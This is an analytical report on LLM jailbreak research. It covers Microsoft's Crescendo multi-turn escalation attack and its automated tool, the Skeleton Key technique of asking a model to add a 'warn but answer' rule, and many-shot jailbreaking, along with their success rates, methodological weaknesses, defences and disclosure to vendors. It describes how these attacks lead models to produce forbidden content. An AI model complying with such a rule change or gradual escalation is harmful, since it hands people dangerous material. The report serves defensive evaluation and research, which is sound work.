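An output filter is better placed to catch the attack, because the forbidden text must eventually appear. In the researchers' manual tests, some of Gemini's answers set off a filter after the model had written them. They counted these as successes, with a special mark, after confirming on an unfiltered version that the model itself had complied. This is a fair test of a model's training, but someone using the Gemini service would presumably not have received the answers. The researchers also pointed out that output filters can miss misinformation, which is hard to identify automatically, and text that attackers have disguised.

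### The tests by hand

Russinovich and colleagues drew up 15 tasks covering illegal activities, self-harm, misinformation, pornography, profanity, sexism, hate speech and violence. They carried out the attack by hand on GPT-4 (through ChatGPT), Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, Claude 2 and Claude 3, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded on nearly every task. They also used the attack to get images that ChatGPT and Gemini would normally refuse to produce, and they ran one escalation after another in the same conversation to add copyrighted quotations to a prohibited text.

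The manual tests show that a skilled user can jailbreak every model on the list with Crescendo. The researchers claimed this and called the results illustrative. The tests are less useful for measuring danger, because they count a profane rant about inflation and instructions for making a toxin as one task each. The people running the attack had also invented it, so an ordinary user might need more than four attempts.

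### The automated version

To measure the attack at scale, the researchers built Crescendomation, a tool that uses one language model to run the conversation with another. They gave GPT-4 a description of the technique and some successful examples, and had it write the opening question. The tool sends each question to the target model, summarises the reply, and passes the summary to GPT-4, which uses it to write the next question.

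GPT-4 also scores the replies. One instance, the Judge, decides whether a reply accomplishes the task and gives it a score out of 100. A second instance checks the Judge's reasoning, because the Judge sometimes recognised that a reply accomplished the task but still marked it as a failure for being unsafe. A third looks for refusals and triggered content filters. If it finds one, the tool deletes the last question from the target's history and GPT-4 tries a different wording. A ChatGPT user can do much the same by editing a message and trying again. The default limits are ten rounds of conversation and ten deletions.

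The researchers ran the tool ten times on each task and reported two success rates. The average attack success rate is the share of runs in which the Judge accepted at least one reply. The binary rate is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded. Ten tries raise the binary rate even for a weak technique, so the average is more informative for comparisons.

For the main comparison, they used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and four other techniques. Two were many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, the automated method from the HarmBench comparison. The other two, Contextual Interaction Attack (CIA) and Chain of Attack (CoA), were earlier multi-turn attacks. CIA asks a series of preparatory questions before the harmful one, and CoA adjusts its prompts as the conversation develops. The table gives the results in percent.

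| Technique | GPT-4, average over runs | GPT-4, tasks broken at least once | Gemini Pro, average over runs | Gemini Pro, tasks broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo (automated) | 56.2 | 98 | 82.6 | 100 |
| PAIR | 40.0 | 76 | 33.0 | 80 |
| Many-shot | 37.0 | 86 | 35.4 | 88 |
| CIA | 35.6 | 82 | 42.4 | 92 |
| CoA | 22.0 | 22 | 24.0 | 24 |

The many-shot row also fills a gap in Anthropic's evidence, because Anthropic had tested requests for dangerous content only on Claude 2.0 and had left Google's models out of its comparison. Microsoft's researchers found that many-shot prompts got prohibited answers from both GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on more than 85% of tasks within ten tries.

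The researchers repeated the comparison between Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4 with 100 randomly chosen HarmBench tasks. Crescendo's average success rate was 63.2%, against 38.9% for many-shot, and it broke 91% of the tasks at least once, against 70%. The researchers broke the remaining nine tasks by hand, so the tool's failures are weak evidence of the technique's limits. They had chosen many-shot for this comparison as the best rival on both measures, although PAIR had a slightly higher average on GPT-4.

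### The claim of a 29–61% advantage

The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2025. In that version's abstract, Russinovich and colleagues claim that the automated attack achieves "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4 and 49-71% on Gemini-Pro" than other leading jailbreaks. These percentages are easy to misread.

The paper's range of 29% to 61% for Crescendo's lead on GPT-4 comes from dividing the gap between Crescendo and each rival by Crescendo's own score. Crescendo scored 56.2, compared with 40.0 for PAIR, the closest rival, and 22.0 for CoA, the weakest. The gaps are 16.2 and 34.2 percentage points, which are 29% and 61% of 56.2. Measured against the rivals' scores instead, the advantage is larger than the paper claims, at about 40% over PAIR and 155% over CoA. The Gemini range was calculated the same way, and there the lead was 40 to 59 percentage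 points.

The researchers did not consistently inflate the result, but they used an unusual calculation that they did not explain in the abstract. Percentage points are the safest way to report the result.

The rival methods were also not tested equally. The researchers ran CoA, which gives the top of the range, once per task with its default settings, but ran the others ten times. This is why CoA's two columns are identical and why its binary rate looks so low next to the others.

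Anthropic had not released its code, so Microsoft's researchers rebuilt many-shot jailbreaking from the paper. The open model that Anthropic had suggested for writing the invented dialogues did not produce usable ones, so they used examples from another public dataset. A prompt with 128 examples came to about 33,000 tokens, too long for the version of GPT-4 they had intended to use. They switched to a version with a 32,000-token window and cut the number of examples to 100. In Anthropic's experiments the success rate was still rising steeply at that length, so the shorter prompt probably made many-shot look somewhat weaker than it can be, though anyone attacking that version of GPT-4 would have had the same limit.

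Using GPT-4 as the judge raises a different problem, because its errors could favor Crescendomation. GPT-4 scored every technique, so a general tendency to be strict or lenient would affect all of them. But a Crescendomation run can give the Judge up to ten replies and needs only one to pass, while a many-shot run produces a single reply. The Judge's scores also guide Crescendomation's next question. If the Judge wrongly passed 2% of failed replies, a figure chosen only for illustration, and its errors were independent, a run of ten failed replies would have about an 18% chance of a false success, compared with 2% for a single failed reply. The researchers checked the highest-scoring results by hand to catch such errors, but their account of the scoring doesn't include a rate of agreement with human labels, which Anthropic had reported for its own judge.

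These doubts matter most for GPT-4, where Crescendo led PAIR by 16 points. On Gemini Pro it led every rival by at least 40 points, a gap that is hard to attribute to the judge or to a weakened competitor. Crescendo was probably the strongest of the five techniques on both models in these tests, though the size of its lead on GPT-4 is known only roughly.

### Differences between models and tasks

The researchers also ran the tool on GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, using a shorter list of 12 severe AdvBench tasks to save money. It succeeded on each of the 12 at least 20% of the time. On the original 15 tasks, Claude 3 and Llama 2 refused more often than the other models and had slightly lower attack success rates overall.

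The attack's success depended more on the topic than on which developer had made the model. The most sexually explicit task was difficult on almost every model, while one of the self-harm tasks succeeded in every run on all of them, and political misinformation was nearly as easy. SC World reported in April that some versions of the attack had a 100% success rate, but that figure applied only to particular tasks, such as election misinformation.

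Model size made little difference. The tool always failed on the same two tasks against both the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and the largest, and it succeeded at least 20% of the time on the rest. Anthropic had found that larger models were often more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, but two sizes of one model are too few to show that Crescendo differs in this respect.

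Finally, the researchers put the questions from successful conversations with other models, unchanged, to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The attack still worked on most tasks, though less well than when the tool adapted its questions to the target. Some of the replayed questions referred to text that the new model had never written, so the results probably understate how well a conversation transfers. At least some of the attack's strength therefore comes from the order of the questions rather than from tailoring them to a particular model.

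### The defences

The researchers tested the automated attack against two academic defences, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, which add a reminder about ethical behaviour to every prompt. According to Russinovich and Salem, the defences lowered the success rate on some tasks, but the attack still worked in many cases, especially with more turns or more chances to rephrase.

Anthropic had cut many-shot jailbreaking's success rate from 61% to 2% with a similar defense, a warning placed around the user's prompt. Reminding the model that it can refuse may help more against many-shot jailbreaking because the prompt ends with an openly harmful question, while the last message in a Crescendo conversation can look harmless. Neither company tested this explanation, and their experiments used different models and tasks.

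The researchers also suggested measures they had not tested. Developers could remove harmful material from the training data, although retraining a large model is expensive and misinformation cannot simply be filtered out. They could also fine-tune models on conversations generated by Crescendomation. Anthropic's attempt to train a model against many-shot jailbreaking had only delayed the attack, and it was not yet known whether the same would happen with Crescendo.

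Microsoft had meanwhile updated the technology behind its own products, including the Copilot assistants. Its post describes two new layers. The first is a multi-turn prompt filter, which examines the whole pattern of the conversation instead of only the latest message. The company found that feeding this longer text to its existing detectors, without improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". This fits how the attack works, because the harmful intent becomes visible when the messages are read together.

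The second layer, which Microsoft calls AI Watchdog, is a separate AI system trained on examples of attacks. It checks both the user's input and the model's output. Microsoft's claim that a separate system avoids the influence of malicious instructions is too strong, since the Watchdog still reads text that an attacker helped to shape. But the Watchdog checks the conversation and doesn't continue it, so the gradual build-up that makes the next small step seem natural should affect it less than the target model.

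Microsoft did not give Crescendo's success rate before or after either change. It said only that the rate fell "significantly", which could mean a fall from 80% to 50% or from 80% to 5%. In the same post, it reported that Spotlighting, its defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents, had cut the success rate of those attacks from more than 20% to below the threshold of detection. Microsoft also did not report how often the new filter stopped harmless conversations. This probably happens more often than with a filter on single messages, because a long discussion of terrorism, drugs or extremism can look like an escalation when it is only getting more detailed.

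Microsoft named Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial service, as an example of the Watchdog approach. The researchers had also used the service's filter to score the attack's results. In the paper, its highest severity scores for GPT-4's answers on the four misinformation tasks were 0, 1, 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, while the GPT-4 Judge's highest scores on the same tasks ranged from 75 to 100 out of 100. The researchers noted that the service does not cover misinformation. These results don't test the Watchdog directly, because scoring the harm in a text is a different task from detecting a jailbreak attempt, but a customer who relied on the service's harm scores alone could have missed most of this misinformation.

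Russinovich and Salem, who co-wrote the paper, later gave a more pessimistic assessment than Microsoft's post. In July 2025 they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, output filters were the only defences against multi-turn jailbreaks. Their discussion of defences did not mention the multi-turn prompt filter that Microsoft had announced 15 months earlier, which works on the input. They may have meant only defences in the academic literature, or they may have thought that the filter did not reduce the attack enough to count. Later tests by outsiders give a better indication of how well either layer of defence worked.

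### The release in PyRIT

Microsoft released the PyRIT toolkit in February 2024, before the Crescendo paper came out (Microsoft, 2024). Its red team had already been using PyRIT, which replaced an earlier tool that Microsoft considered unsuited to generative AI. The researchers later added open-source code for Crescendomation to the toolkit. They also gave Crescendomation and examples of manual attacks to the affected companies, which had three months' notice before publication, according to Russinovich and Salem.

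An archived version of the code for the conference paper, *PyRIT* (2025), dates from January 2025. Crescendo has since become a standard part of the PyRIT toolkit, with the same limits of ten turns and ten deletions as in the experiments. According to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025), the company built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications, in April 2025 so that customers could test their own systems against simulated attackers.

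Publishing the tool probably did little to help someone who wanted one harmful answer, because the technique needs no programming and the researchers got better results by hand. Automation mainly helps people who need to run the attack hundreds of times, such as developers checking a new model or anyone trying to produce misinformation in bulk. The tool requires API access and a capable model to play the attacker, and the researchers found that when GPT-4 played that role, its safety training sometimes made it refuse to write the attack.

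## Microsoft's Skeleton Key, June 2024

Microsoft announced another jailbreak, Skeleton Key, two months after its Crescendo post. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business and a co-author of the Crescendo paper, described it in a blog post dated 26 June 2024 by ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. Microsoft had already mentioned the technique at its Build conference under the name Master Key. The post makes a stronger claim than either of the April papers but offers much less evidence.

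### How the attack works

In a Skeleton Key attack, the user asks the model to add a rule that it must answer every request, with a warning in front of any answer it would normally refuse to give. Microsoft describes this as asking the model "to augment, rather than change" its guidelines. If the attack succeeds, the model acknowledges the new rule and then follows it. In Microsoft's example, the user also gives a respectable reason for the request, which makes some models more likely to comply.

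The technique resembles the older "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told ChatGPT to abandon its rules. Skeleton Key adds a rule instead, which is probably harder for a model to recognise as an attack because the new rule still calls for a kind of caution. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested defences against attacks including Skeleton Key. They explain it as a case of competing objectives, in which instruction-following prevails over refusal.

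If that explanation is right, a model that follows instructions better could be easier to attack this way. Microsoft's AI red team found a hint of this in its tests of Phi-3, the company's family of small language models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following users' instructions, and suggests that this may also make them more susceptible to jailbreaks. The model's own acknowledgement may matter too, because the model then continues from text it generated itself, which is also how Crescendo works. The Crescendo researchers used their swear-word conversation to separate such influences, but Microsoft published no similar experiment.

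After a successful Skeleton Key attack, the user can ask directly for forbidden content on one unrelated subject after another. A Crescendo attacker has to disguise the request and escalate separately for each subject, so Skeleton Key takes less skill and less time per answer. But it should also be easier to detect, because an input filter could catch either the message meant to rewrite the model's rules or the openly harmful questions that follow.

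Microsoft calls Skeleton Key a multi-turn strategy, though the label fits Crescendo better because Skeleton Key does not depend on a gradual build-up. One message changes the rules, and later messages take advantage of the change.

### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024 and reported that it worked on seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The tasks covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship" on these tasks, with the warning before the answer. Microsoft informed the developers before publishing.

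The list marks the Llama and Gemini models as "base" and the other five as "hosted", without defining either word. "Base" usually describes a model that has not yet had its safety training, but it cannot mean that here, because Llama 3 70B Instruct is the trained version. Microsoft may have meant the model on its own, without a provider's service around it, but Gemini Pro was available only through Google. The distinction matters because a provider's service may add filters, and a jailbreak that gets past both the model and its filters is more serious than one that gets past the model alone. Microsoft wrote that the output "appears to be completely unfiltered", which could mean either that the filters failed or that none were switched on.

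### What the post leaves out

Microsoft gave no attack success rate for any model. It did not say how many tasks it tried, how many attempts it allowed for each, who judged the answers, or how many models it tested in total. It said that "all the affected models" complied, but this covers only the seven models on which the attack worked and leaves out any that resisted. GPT-4 did resist, so Microsoft tested at least eight models.

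The meaning of "complied fully" depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose Microsoft tried one task in each of the eight categories it listed and a model complied with all eight. If the tasks are independent, a technique that works on only 69% of tasks would still succeed on all eight about 5% of the time, so the result could not confidently rule out a rate that low. With 100 tasks and no failures, the same reasoning would put the rate at 97% or higher. Retries would weaken the result further. If Microsoft allowed four attempts per task, as Russinovich and his co-authors did in their manual tests of Crescendo, a 69% chance per task corresponds to only about 25% per attempt. An attacker who can retry may not care about the difference, but a developer needs a starting figure to tell whether a defence has helped.

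The measured success rate also depends on how the answers are graded. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a comparison of defences against jailbreaks, used an AI model as the grader. The model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. If Microsoft's staff judged the answers by hand, they avoided this problem, but readers would still need to know what they counted as full compliance.

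Microsoft also wrote that the attack reveals the extent of a model's knowledge. But an uncensored answer can still be wrong. Checking the claim would require an expert to judge whether answers on topics such as bioweapons were correct, and Microsoft reported no such check. Anthropic's scoring of many-shot jailbreaking had the same limitation, though its paper at least made clear what it had measured.

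Microsoft published figures of this kind in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), first released that summer. The paper reports how often simulated conversations got models to break the behaviour they had learned in safety training. The rates were 10.7% to 12.3% for Microsoft's three Phi-3 models, 11.4% for Google's Gemma 7B, 13.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 15.6% for Mistral 7B. Each rate is the share of test samples that GPT-4 scored at least 1 on a severity scale from 0 to 7. The test was general and did not measure Skeleton Key in particular. But it used a defined measure and compared Microsoft's own models with its competitors', whereas the list in the Skeleton Key post includes no Phi model.

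The announcement also came without a research paper like Crescendo's, which other researchers could use to rebuild the experiments. In their red-team paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues, including Russinovich, call Skeleton Key and Crescendo "highly effective" against a wide range of models. They cite the research paper for Crescendo but nothing for Skeleton Key, and give no success rate for either.

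Anyone with PyRIT can try the technique on a current model, but this cannot confirm the results from April and May 2024, because Microsoft did not publish the tasks and providers update their hosted models.

The trade press mostly passed the claim on unchanged. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Finds Multiple AI Models Susceptible to 'Skeleton Key' Attacks* and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details ‘Skeleton Key’ AI Jailbreak Technique* both repeated the sentence about full compliance, and neither mentioned that Microsoft gave no numbers to support it.

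### Evidence from outside Microsoft

The best independent evidence comes from Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a research training programme. They ran Skeleton Key and five other attacks, including Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking, on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The targets were GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, each with a separate classifier screening its inputs. The researchers left out any attack that never succeeded on a given model. This excluded only many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o, so Skeleton Key worked at least once on all three models.

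This confirms that the technique is real and affects models from several developers, but not that models comply fully, since a single success out of 100 would have kept Skeleton Key in the study. Of the three models, only GPT-4o was also on Microsoft's list. The other two were smaller relatives of models on it.

After the announcement, TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* reported an informal test of the published example on two consumer chatbots. Gemini complied and ChatGPT refused. One question to each product is weak evidence about either, and the article does not say which OpenAI model ChatGPT was using. Still, the refusal suggests that a result for GPT-4o in May may not hold for everything OpenAI sold in late June.

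The technique was still of some use in 2026. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) used a variant of it against Meta's Llama Scout, a 2025 model, and it produced the most severe finding of their case study. Their overall attack success rate of about 85% is for a combination of methods, so it does not measure Skeleton Key on its own. All three work for Dreadnode, a security company whose testing software the paper presents, and Dheekonda had earlier co-written Microsoft's red-team paper. None of these tests covered Claude 3 Opus or Command R Plus.

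### The GPT-4 exception

GPT-4 resisted when the request to update its behaviour was in the user's message, but complied when the same kind of request was in the system message. Microsoft noted that most software built on GPT-4 does not let users write the system message, but that anyone using the model through its API can. It concluded that GPT-4's separation of system and user messages "is successfully reducing attackers' ability to override behavior".

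The comparison is the closest the post comes to a controlled experiment, because the outcome changed when the position of the request changed. It suggests that a model can learn to rank instructions by where they come from. A user's attempt to change the rules then fails because users lack the authority to change them, however reasonable the change sounds. This is a better defence than trying to recognise every suspicious phrase, since it does not depend on the wording. It also addresses the weakness shown in Microsoft's diagram of Skeleton Key, in which the user's prompt overrides the system message.

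GPT-4 did not have a general solution, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, from the same developer, both complied. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4, so whatever made GPT-4 resistant had not carried over reliably. Without success rates, it is also impossible to say whether GPT-4 ignored such requests from users almost always or only more often than the other models did. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-4 "included some mitigations" against the technique, but Microsoft had only inferred from the model's behaviour that the separation was responsible.

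Ranking the builder above the user also protects against only some attackers. It stops a customer from talking a company's chatbot out of the company's instructions, but someone who wants help with explosives can become the builder by opening a developer account and writing the system message. To resist this, a model would have to rank its developer's safety rules above the builder's instructions as well, and the result for GPT-4 suggests that it did not do so reliably. Half a year later, Bullwinkel and colleagues described the same underlying difficulty in a discussion of malicious instructions hidden in emails, writing that language models "often struggle" to tell system-level instructions from user data.

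### The fixes, layer by layer

Microsoft could not retrain its competitors' models, so most of the measures it announced work outside the model, and many are services that Microsoft sells. The table lists each measure, whom Microsoft's version protects, and whether another developer could build an equivalent.

| Measure | Microsoft's version | Whom it protects | Can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
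| Input filter | Prompt Shields, part of Azure AI Content Safety | Azure customers | Yes, with their own classifier |
| System message | Published guidance on wording | Any application whose builder follows it | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Output filter | Azure AI Content Safety | Azure customers | Yes, with their own classifier |
| Abuse monitoring | A feature of Azure OpenAI Service | Services that run on it | Yes, if they can see their users' traffic |
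| Updates to Copilot | Changes that Microsoft did not describe | Users of Copilot and Microsoft's other AI products | No |

Prompt Shields filters what the user sends before the model reads it. Microsoft switched it on by default for models that it hosts as a service in the Azure catalogue, so customers who used Mistral Large there had some protection, while those who used it directly from Mistral did not have this filter. Customers can adjust how severe an input must be before the filter blocks it, and Microsoft recommended the most restrictive setting. That setting presumably blocks more harmless requests too, but Microsoft did not say how many.

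This layer should probably work against Skeleton Key, since a message that rewrites a model's rules looks unlike most ordinary requests. Peng and colleagues tested the general approach by taking one successful example of each of their six attacks, having a language model generate many similar ones, and training an input classifier on the result. Across the six attacks and three models, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6%, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the attacks that the classifier had not seen. The classifier blocked few additional harmless requests. A filter that matched text patterns did well on the original attacks but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones, so a developer who only searched for the wording in Microsoft's post would get a weaker defence. These averages do not show how much of the improvement came from Skeleton Key.

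Microsoft advised developers to add an instruction to the system message telling the model to prevent any attempt to undermine its safety instructions. Any developer can do this in a few minutes, on any model. But Skeleton Key targets the system message itself, and on the seven models Microsoft listed, a user's message could override the model's existing rules. An added instruction may still help, as Anthropic's added warning did against many-shot jailbreaking, but Microsoft gave no measurement of its effect. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a related defence that attached protective text to each prompt ended up letting through more attacks than the trained classifier did.

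**Output filter.** A second filter in Azure AI Content Safety checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It should catch Skeleton Key answers more easily than those from most jailbreaks, because both the request and the reply are explicit. It is more likely to miss the political content in Microsoft's tests, because the Crescendo researchers had noted that this service does not cover misinformation.

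**Abuse monitoring.** A separate AI system looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse of a service. It suits an attack that lets one user make many forbidden requests in succession, since the requests form a pattern. But it may not stop the first harmful answer, and on some subjects even one is unacceptable. Any company that runs a model as a service could build something similar. Nobody can monitor this way when an attacker runs a model such as Llama 3 on their own hardware, and the attacker can leave out the other layers too.

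Microsoft updated the language-model technology behind Copilot and its other AI products "to mitigate the impact" of the attack. It did not say whether this meant more training, better filters or a new system message, so other developers could not learn from it. Dark Reading's *Dangerous AI Workaround* reported that Microsoft had "fixed the problem in Azure". Microsoft itself said, more cautiously, that it had "addressed the issue" there by using Prompt Shields to detect and block this type of attack. Dark Reading also told administrators that they still had to install any fixes from the other developers. That applies to organisations running a downloaded model such as Llama 3, while the provider of a hosted model makes the change itself.

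Microsoft did not report how much any of these layers reduced the attack's success. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time on an undefended model. Five of the seven safeguards tested left the rate within the margin of error of 74%, and only a guard model, a separate model that blocks suspicious requests, cut it substantially, to 3%. These results are for kinds of safeguard, so they do not transfer directly to Microsoft's products. But they suggest that a developer who could use only one of the measures on Microsoft's list should choose a separate filter over a longer system message.

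## What rival developers were told and how they responded

Microsoft and Anthropic could start defending their own products as soon as they understood an attack, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Cohere had to learn of it from the finder or the press. Microsoft and Anthropic both say they warned other developers before going public. The warnings were private, so almost everything in the table comes only from the two companies' own statements.

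| | Many-shot jailbreaking | Crescendo | Skeleton Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the finder says it told | Other AI developers, and researchers at universities and competing companies, all unnamed | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft | The "affected AI vendors" |
| Date of the warning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Length of notice | Not stated | Three months | Not stated |
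| Material supplied | "The details" | Examples of attacks done by hand, and the automated tool | "This research" |
| Full publication | 2 April 2024 | 2 April 2024 | 26 June 2024 |
| Reaction that the finder reported | None | No complaints or requests for delay; one organisation worked on its filters with the researchers | None |

### Anthropic's confidential briefings

Anthropic wrote early in its post that it had briefed other AI developers in advance, and later that it had confidentially shared the details with "many of our fellow researchers" at universities and competing companies. Both statements may describe the same conversations, but telling a researcher is different from briefing their company. A researcher who hears the details in confidence may not feel free to pass them on to the product or security team, which can change a filter.

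Anthropic tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, so those three companies had the most reason to be warned. Google's case is less clear, and if Anthropic did brief Google, it had no published result on a Gemini model to show.

Without dates, it is hard to judge whether competitors had enough time to respond. Anthropic could have told them six months before publication or only a week before. With a week's notice, a competitor might have had time to add a warning to its prompts, but little time to test whether the warning worsened responses to ordinary requests.

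### Crescendo's three months

The Crescendo researchers gave the fullest account. In an early version of their paper, Russinovich and colleagues wrote that they had reported the attack to "all impacted organizations" and given them the automated tool, Crescendomation, and detailed examples of manual attacks. They did not name the companies or give a time period. In a later version, they listed the five companies in the table and mentioned the three months, the lack of complaints and the work on filters.

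One of the five is Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so only four outside companies received a warning. Those four made the models in the paper's experiments, so "impacted" seems to have meant "tested". Mistral and Cohere are not on the list, although Crescendo needs only an ordinary conversation and there was no reason to think their models were immune. Peng and colleagues later used the attack successfully on Mistral 7B. Unless someone told them informally, Mistral and Cohere would have learned of Crescendo on the same day as everyone else.

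The companies on the list received Crescendomation, a tool that let them attack their own models, including unreleased ones, and see whether a new filter made a difference. This was much more useful than a written description, which would have required them to rebuild the attack before testing anything. Anthropic benefited less than the others, at least at first. Microsoft's researchers had applied for API access to Claude 2 and had not received it, so they had never run the tool on that model and could show Anthropic only the attacks they had done by hand.

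Mark Russinovich described that manual work in *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks*, a 2024 interview on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He examined competitors' products as an ordinary customer, signing up for the major chat services and downloading open models onto Azure machines. Some companies later agreed to test each other's models.

Microsoft's researchers gave two accounts of when they notified rival companies. In the later version of the paper, they wrote that they did so three months "prior to submitting our work". In a 2025 article, Russinovich and Salem wrote that it was "three months before publication". If "submitting" meant sending the paper to USENIX Security, where it appeared more than a year after the preprint, the companies might have had little or no warning before the preprint.

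The three months probably came before the preprint, because the researchers say they held off publishing during that time. The early version of the paper also mentions the reports to the companies in the past tense. Russinovich's account fits this timing. He said on the podcast that he had tried Crescendo on all the major models "over the Christmas holidays", which must mean those of 2023, and found every one susceptible. Three months before 2 April is 2 January, so the warnings would have gone out almost as soon as he finished.

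According to Russinovich, Ahmed Salem joined the work after these manual tests and then built Crescendomation, so the companies can't have received the tool at New Year. They may have received the manual examples first and the tool some weeks later, or "three months" may be a rounded figure. Either way, they probably had the tool for less than the full three months, though nobody involved has said when they received it.

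Three months is about the same as Project Zero's 90-day deadline for software disclosure and twice CERT/CC's 45 days. But the Crescendo researchers did not allow a further interval like the 30 days Project Zero gives after a fix. They published the method and results together, with links to a complete successful conversation with ChatGPT and another with Gemini Ultra.

### Skeleton Key before the post

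Microsoft wrote in its post of 26 June that it had shared the research with the affected vendors "before publication". By then it had already discussed the technique in public twice, first in Russinovich's talk on AI security at its Build conference in late May. Microsoft says the talk covered the technique "briefly", under the name Master Key, and SecurityWeek also describes it as a mention. Microsoft's wording leaves unclear how much the audience saw, which could be anything from the name and general idea to a working demonstration.

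In the podcast, released on 19 June, Russinovich went much further. He explained how he had found the weakness one Sunday evening while trying out Llama 3, described what he asked for and how the model replied, and named the other models on which it worked, including ones from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. His explanation was detailed enough for a listener to try the attack, so Skeleton Key was effectively public a week before the post that announced it.

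Microsoft's phrase "before publication" could refer to the conference, the podcast or the post. If it means the post, Microsoft may have warned the vendors as late as June, after Russinovich had discussed the technique at Build. He first found the weakness on Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April, so the vendors had at most about five weeks' notice before Build, or ten weeks before the post. These limits assume that he found the weakness on the day of the release and reported it at once. Five weeks is shorter than CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period, and ten weeks is shorter than Project Zero's 90-day period.

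The vendors probably heard about Skeleton Key between late April and mid-June, and Microsoft probably did not treat the Build talk as publication. Short notice would matter less for Skeleton Key than for Crescendo, because Skeleton Key's messages are easier to filter. But Microsoft gave its competitors less time to respond to Skeleton Key, which it described as the more complete bypass, and first revealed the method in an interview.

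Microsoft appears to have notified more companies about Skeleton Key than about Crescendo. It did not name the recipients, but "affected AI vendors" almost certainly means the six companies whose seven models were in its post. Two of them, Mistral and Cohere, had not been on the Crescendo list.

### What the rivals did

The only action by a warned company that either finder reported was work on one company's filters after Crescendo, and that company may not have been a rival. Russinovich and Salem listed the companies they had notified, including Microsoft, and then wrote that "one vendor" had collaborated with them to improve its filters. Their phrasing suggests an outside company, but Microsoft is the only company on the list known to have changed its filters because of Crescendo, and it described those changes in its own post. If the vendor was OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, a private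 warning led to a private fix, which is what coordinated disclosure is for. If it was Microsoft, the researchers have reported no specific response from a competitor.

In its April post, Microsoft had said that the vendors were aware of Crescendo's potential impact and "focused on protecting their respective platforms". This is a competitor's account, and it names neither the vendors nor any measure they took. The absence of complaints is also hard to interpret. In ordinary software disclosure, a vendor that asks for more time is usually still working on a patch. The four companies that made no such request may have fixed the problem before the deadline, or may have decided that it didn't need fixing.

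Microsoft asked little of other vendors. It told them about Crescendo so that they could check whether they were affected and act as they thought appropriate. For Skeleton Key, it offered help with mitigations "as needed". Russinovich explained on the podcast why a stronger request would have made little sense. He said Microsoft had debated whether jailbreaks could be fixed and concluded that they could not, because today's models are inherently susceptible to them. A company that believes this can't make a fix the condition for publishing, so vendors can't easily be said to have failed by not providing one.

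Microsoft made the only public fix for rivals' models. Its Prompt Shields filter covered the copies hosted on Azure, and the developers of those models did not have to do anything.

Press coverage adds little about the rivals. Business Insider's *It's dangerously easy to 'jailbreak' AI models* (2024) named all six companies whose models Microsoft had found vulnerable and reported Microsoft's account of its own updates, but quoted none of the six. The companies may still have responded in model cards or release notes, which journalists covering a blog post would have had little reason to read.

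The models that the companies released during this period give a partial view of what the warnings achieved. Claude 3 came out in March 2024, about two months after the apparent date of the Crescendo notice, and Llama 3 came out six weeks later. The Crescendo researchers jailbroke both. Russinovich said on the podcast in June that all the models he had originally tried were still susceptible. Notice of two or three months therefore did not produce a model that resisted the attack, but this does not show that Anthropic or Meta ignored the warning. Safety training for a model may be largely complete two months before release, and an attack that has become less reliable still counts as working if it succeeds after a few tries.

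### Why silence proves little

A developer can fix a hosted model without telling anyone. Russinovich gave an example from early 2023, when Microsoft was preparing to launch Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4. He and other testers were finding new jailbreaks every few days and recording them in spreadsheets. The Bing team added its own defences and passed the findings to OpenAI, which worked on the model's training. He said GPT-4 "got stronger and stronger". Outsiders would have noticed, at most, that some old tricks had stopped working.

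Microsoft was warning a business partner, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to act because Microsoft was about to build a product on the model. Google and Anthropic had no such arrangement with Microsoft. The example shows that private fixes happen, but not how likely they were in 2024.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about a successful fix. Describing a new filter helps the people trying to get around it, and announcing that a jailbreak no longer works encourages users to try to prove otherwise. A developer's models could also have become more resistant through a general improvement to training that had nothing to do with the warning. A company would probably say nothing whether it fixed the problem quietly, judged it unimportant, or never passed the warning to the right team.

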